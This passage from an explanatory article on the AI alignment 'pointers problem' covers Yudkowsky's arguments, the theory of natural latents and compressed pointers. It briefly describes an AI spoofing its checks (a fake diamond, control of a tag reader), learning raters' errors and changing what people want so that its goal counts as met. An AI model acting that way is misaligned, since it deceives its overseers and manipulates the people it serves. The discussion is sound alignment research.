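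Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues more broadly in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody knows how to train a system with sensory inputs, rewards and loss functions (the scores that training tries to reduce) so that its goal points at particular things in its environment. He says that these tools can at best, on paper, align the system with fairly shallow functions of its sense data and rewards. He adds that no known test on webcam images guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe.

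Yudkowsky allows that a goal could come to point at the environment by accident, as human goals partly do, but claims that developers can't bring this about reliably. He also argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors, which is the same problem as the human simulator.

The most common reply is that language models already grasp human concepts. This does count against another claim in *AGI Ruin*, that an AI does not think in the concepts people use. Yudkowsky's example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) lists evidence that people and neural networks converge on similar concepts. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside networks, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations, which may be why merging networks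 often works.

The reply is weaker against the claim about pointing, which concerns what a system's goal depends on rather than what the system can represent. Robots that follow a chosen person or fetch a named object show that developers can build useful links to particular things. But those links rely on camera images, and a printed umbrella misled the trackers in three commercial drones. Nobody has shown that such a link would keep working if the agent were searching for ways to satisfy its goal without the object. A simulator can reward an agent using an object's ID, but this doesn't refute the claim either, because the object in a simulator is data that the reward program can read.

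*Half-baked idea*, a forum post from February 2025, proposes a way to make an AI care about the animals in a room rather than their images on a camera. The AI would look for objects that move like the images, and prefer a model of the world with as many such objects as possible. Most things that move like animals never appear on the camera, so a model of the whole room should contain more of them than a model of the screen. The post leaves open how to stop the AI from inventing extra objects to improve its model's score. A commenter objected that the AI might apply the description to the wrong things, such as individual cells or atoms.

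### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell approach the problem by asking when one agent's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another agent's model. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two parts of the world that both agents can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in one agent's model. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

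This means that once Λ is known, one part gives no further information about the other. The second condition is redundancy:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx 0, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0$$

This means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ almost exactly.

Suppose someone rolls a biased die 1,000 times. Once the bias is known, the first 500 rolls give no further information about the last 500, so the bias satisfies mediation. Either set of 500 also gives a good estimate of the bias, so it satisfies redundancy. Similarly, any moderately large portion of a gas is enough to determine its temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are roughly independent.

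Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable is also redundant, Bob's variable determines it, however different his model is otherwise. This is because the value of Alice's variable can be determined from either *X*<sub>1</sub> or *X*<sub>2</sub> alone, and Bob's variable accounts for everything they share. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

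They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be sure of a translation only if her variable can be recovered from *X*<sub>1</sub> alone and, by the same argument, from *X*<sub>2</sub> alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The conditions don't have to hold exactly. In one example, someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in each. Given one batch, the uncertainty about the other's result averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

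Natural latents could provide some of the translations missing in the pointers problem. If "diamond" is a natural latent for people, a researcher could look inside an AI for a variable that meets the same two conditions, and would know it carried the same information. Wentworth's plan, as he summarises it in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is to find a good goal among the AI's internal concepts and redirect the AI's search towards it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* stresses that the AI's goal has to be connected to the concept itself. Keeping track of which concepts people have isn't enough, since an AI could do that without making them part of its goal, just as a historian can describe a religion without believing in it.

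One remaining difficulty is that an AI that knows more than people do will make different predictions about many things. The theorems need agreement only about the two chosen parts of the world, but a participant in a discussion of *Natural Latents* acknowledges that they can fail when that agreement is only approximate. Adragna also asks which natural latents an AI would learn, since any set of data seems to contain a huge number. In a collection of ten dogs, for example, what all the dogs share may be a natural latent, but so may what any smaller group of them shares, and ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more.

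A goal that points at a particular object has to distinguish that object from an exact twin. Suppose we have one set of photographs of a cup from the morning and another from the evening. The cup's colour and shape can be worked out from either set, so they are good candidates for a natural latent. But an exact twin would have the same colour and shape, so to pick out this cup, the latent would also have to include its path through the day. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* similarly complains that work on natural latents lumps together things that seem importantly different, and distinguishes a particular tree from the concept of a tree.

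The same commenter doubts that the concepts most important to human values are natural for an AI. Concepts such as love and humour, and the ways people would revise their values after long reflection, may depend on how human minds work. If so, an AI could share our concepts of diamonds and temperature without sharing the concepts most important to our values.

Wentworth calls natural latents a foothold, and in 2025 he shifted his main focus to finding the next one. The conditions specify which information a high-level description has to contain, but give much less guidance on how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. It is even less clear how trained networks represent the structure of their environment. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of the field, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on these questions.

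### How far the cup is a guide

The training data doesn't distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator, so they are like two identical cups. The fake diamond and the video of a bridge are spoofs. A translation between models can also fail in the way a robot does when it brings whatever cup is left. If the person's concept of "lucky" has no counterpart in the AI's model, the AI should report that rather than quietly substitute something similar, such as making the person feel lucky.

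Values differ from cups mainly in that they are not objects. The owner can tag a cup, and a tester can put a hidden mark on its base to check later, but neither can do this with fairness or a friend's happiness. The SmartVault's diamond is an intermediate case, because its owner could tag it but the AI might control the tag reader.

Asking also works less well. When a robot holds up a cup and asks "This one?", the owner usually knows the answer, but someone asked what makes a life go well may not know, or may answer differently depending on how the AI words the question.

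One response is to give the AI a goal that refers to people's values without listing them. In a 2021 post also called *The Pointers Problem*, Demski describes such a "compressed pointer", an abstract goal of cooperating with human goals that an AI could have while knowing very little about humans. This resembles the role reading of "fetch this cup", because the goal is whatever people turn out to want. It has the same loophole, since an AI could succeed by changing what people want. The task-giver can close the loophole by specifying people's wishes at a fixed time, but then the AI would keep serving those wishes after people had changed their minds for good reasons.
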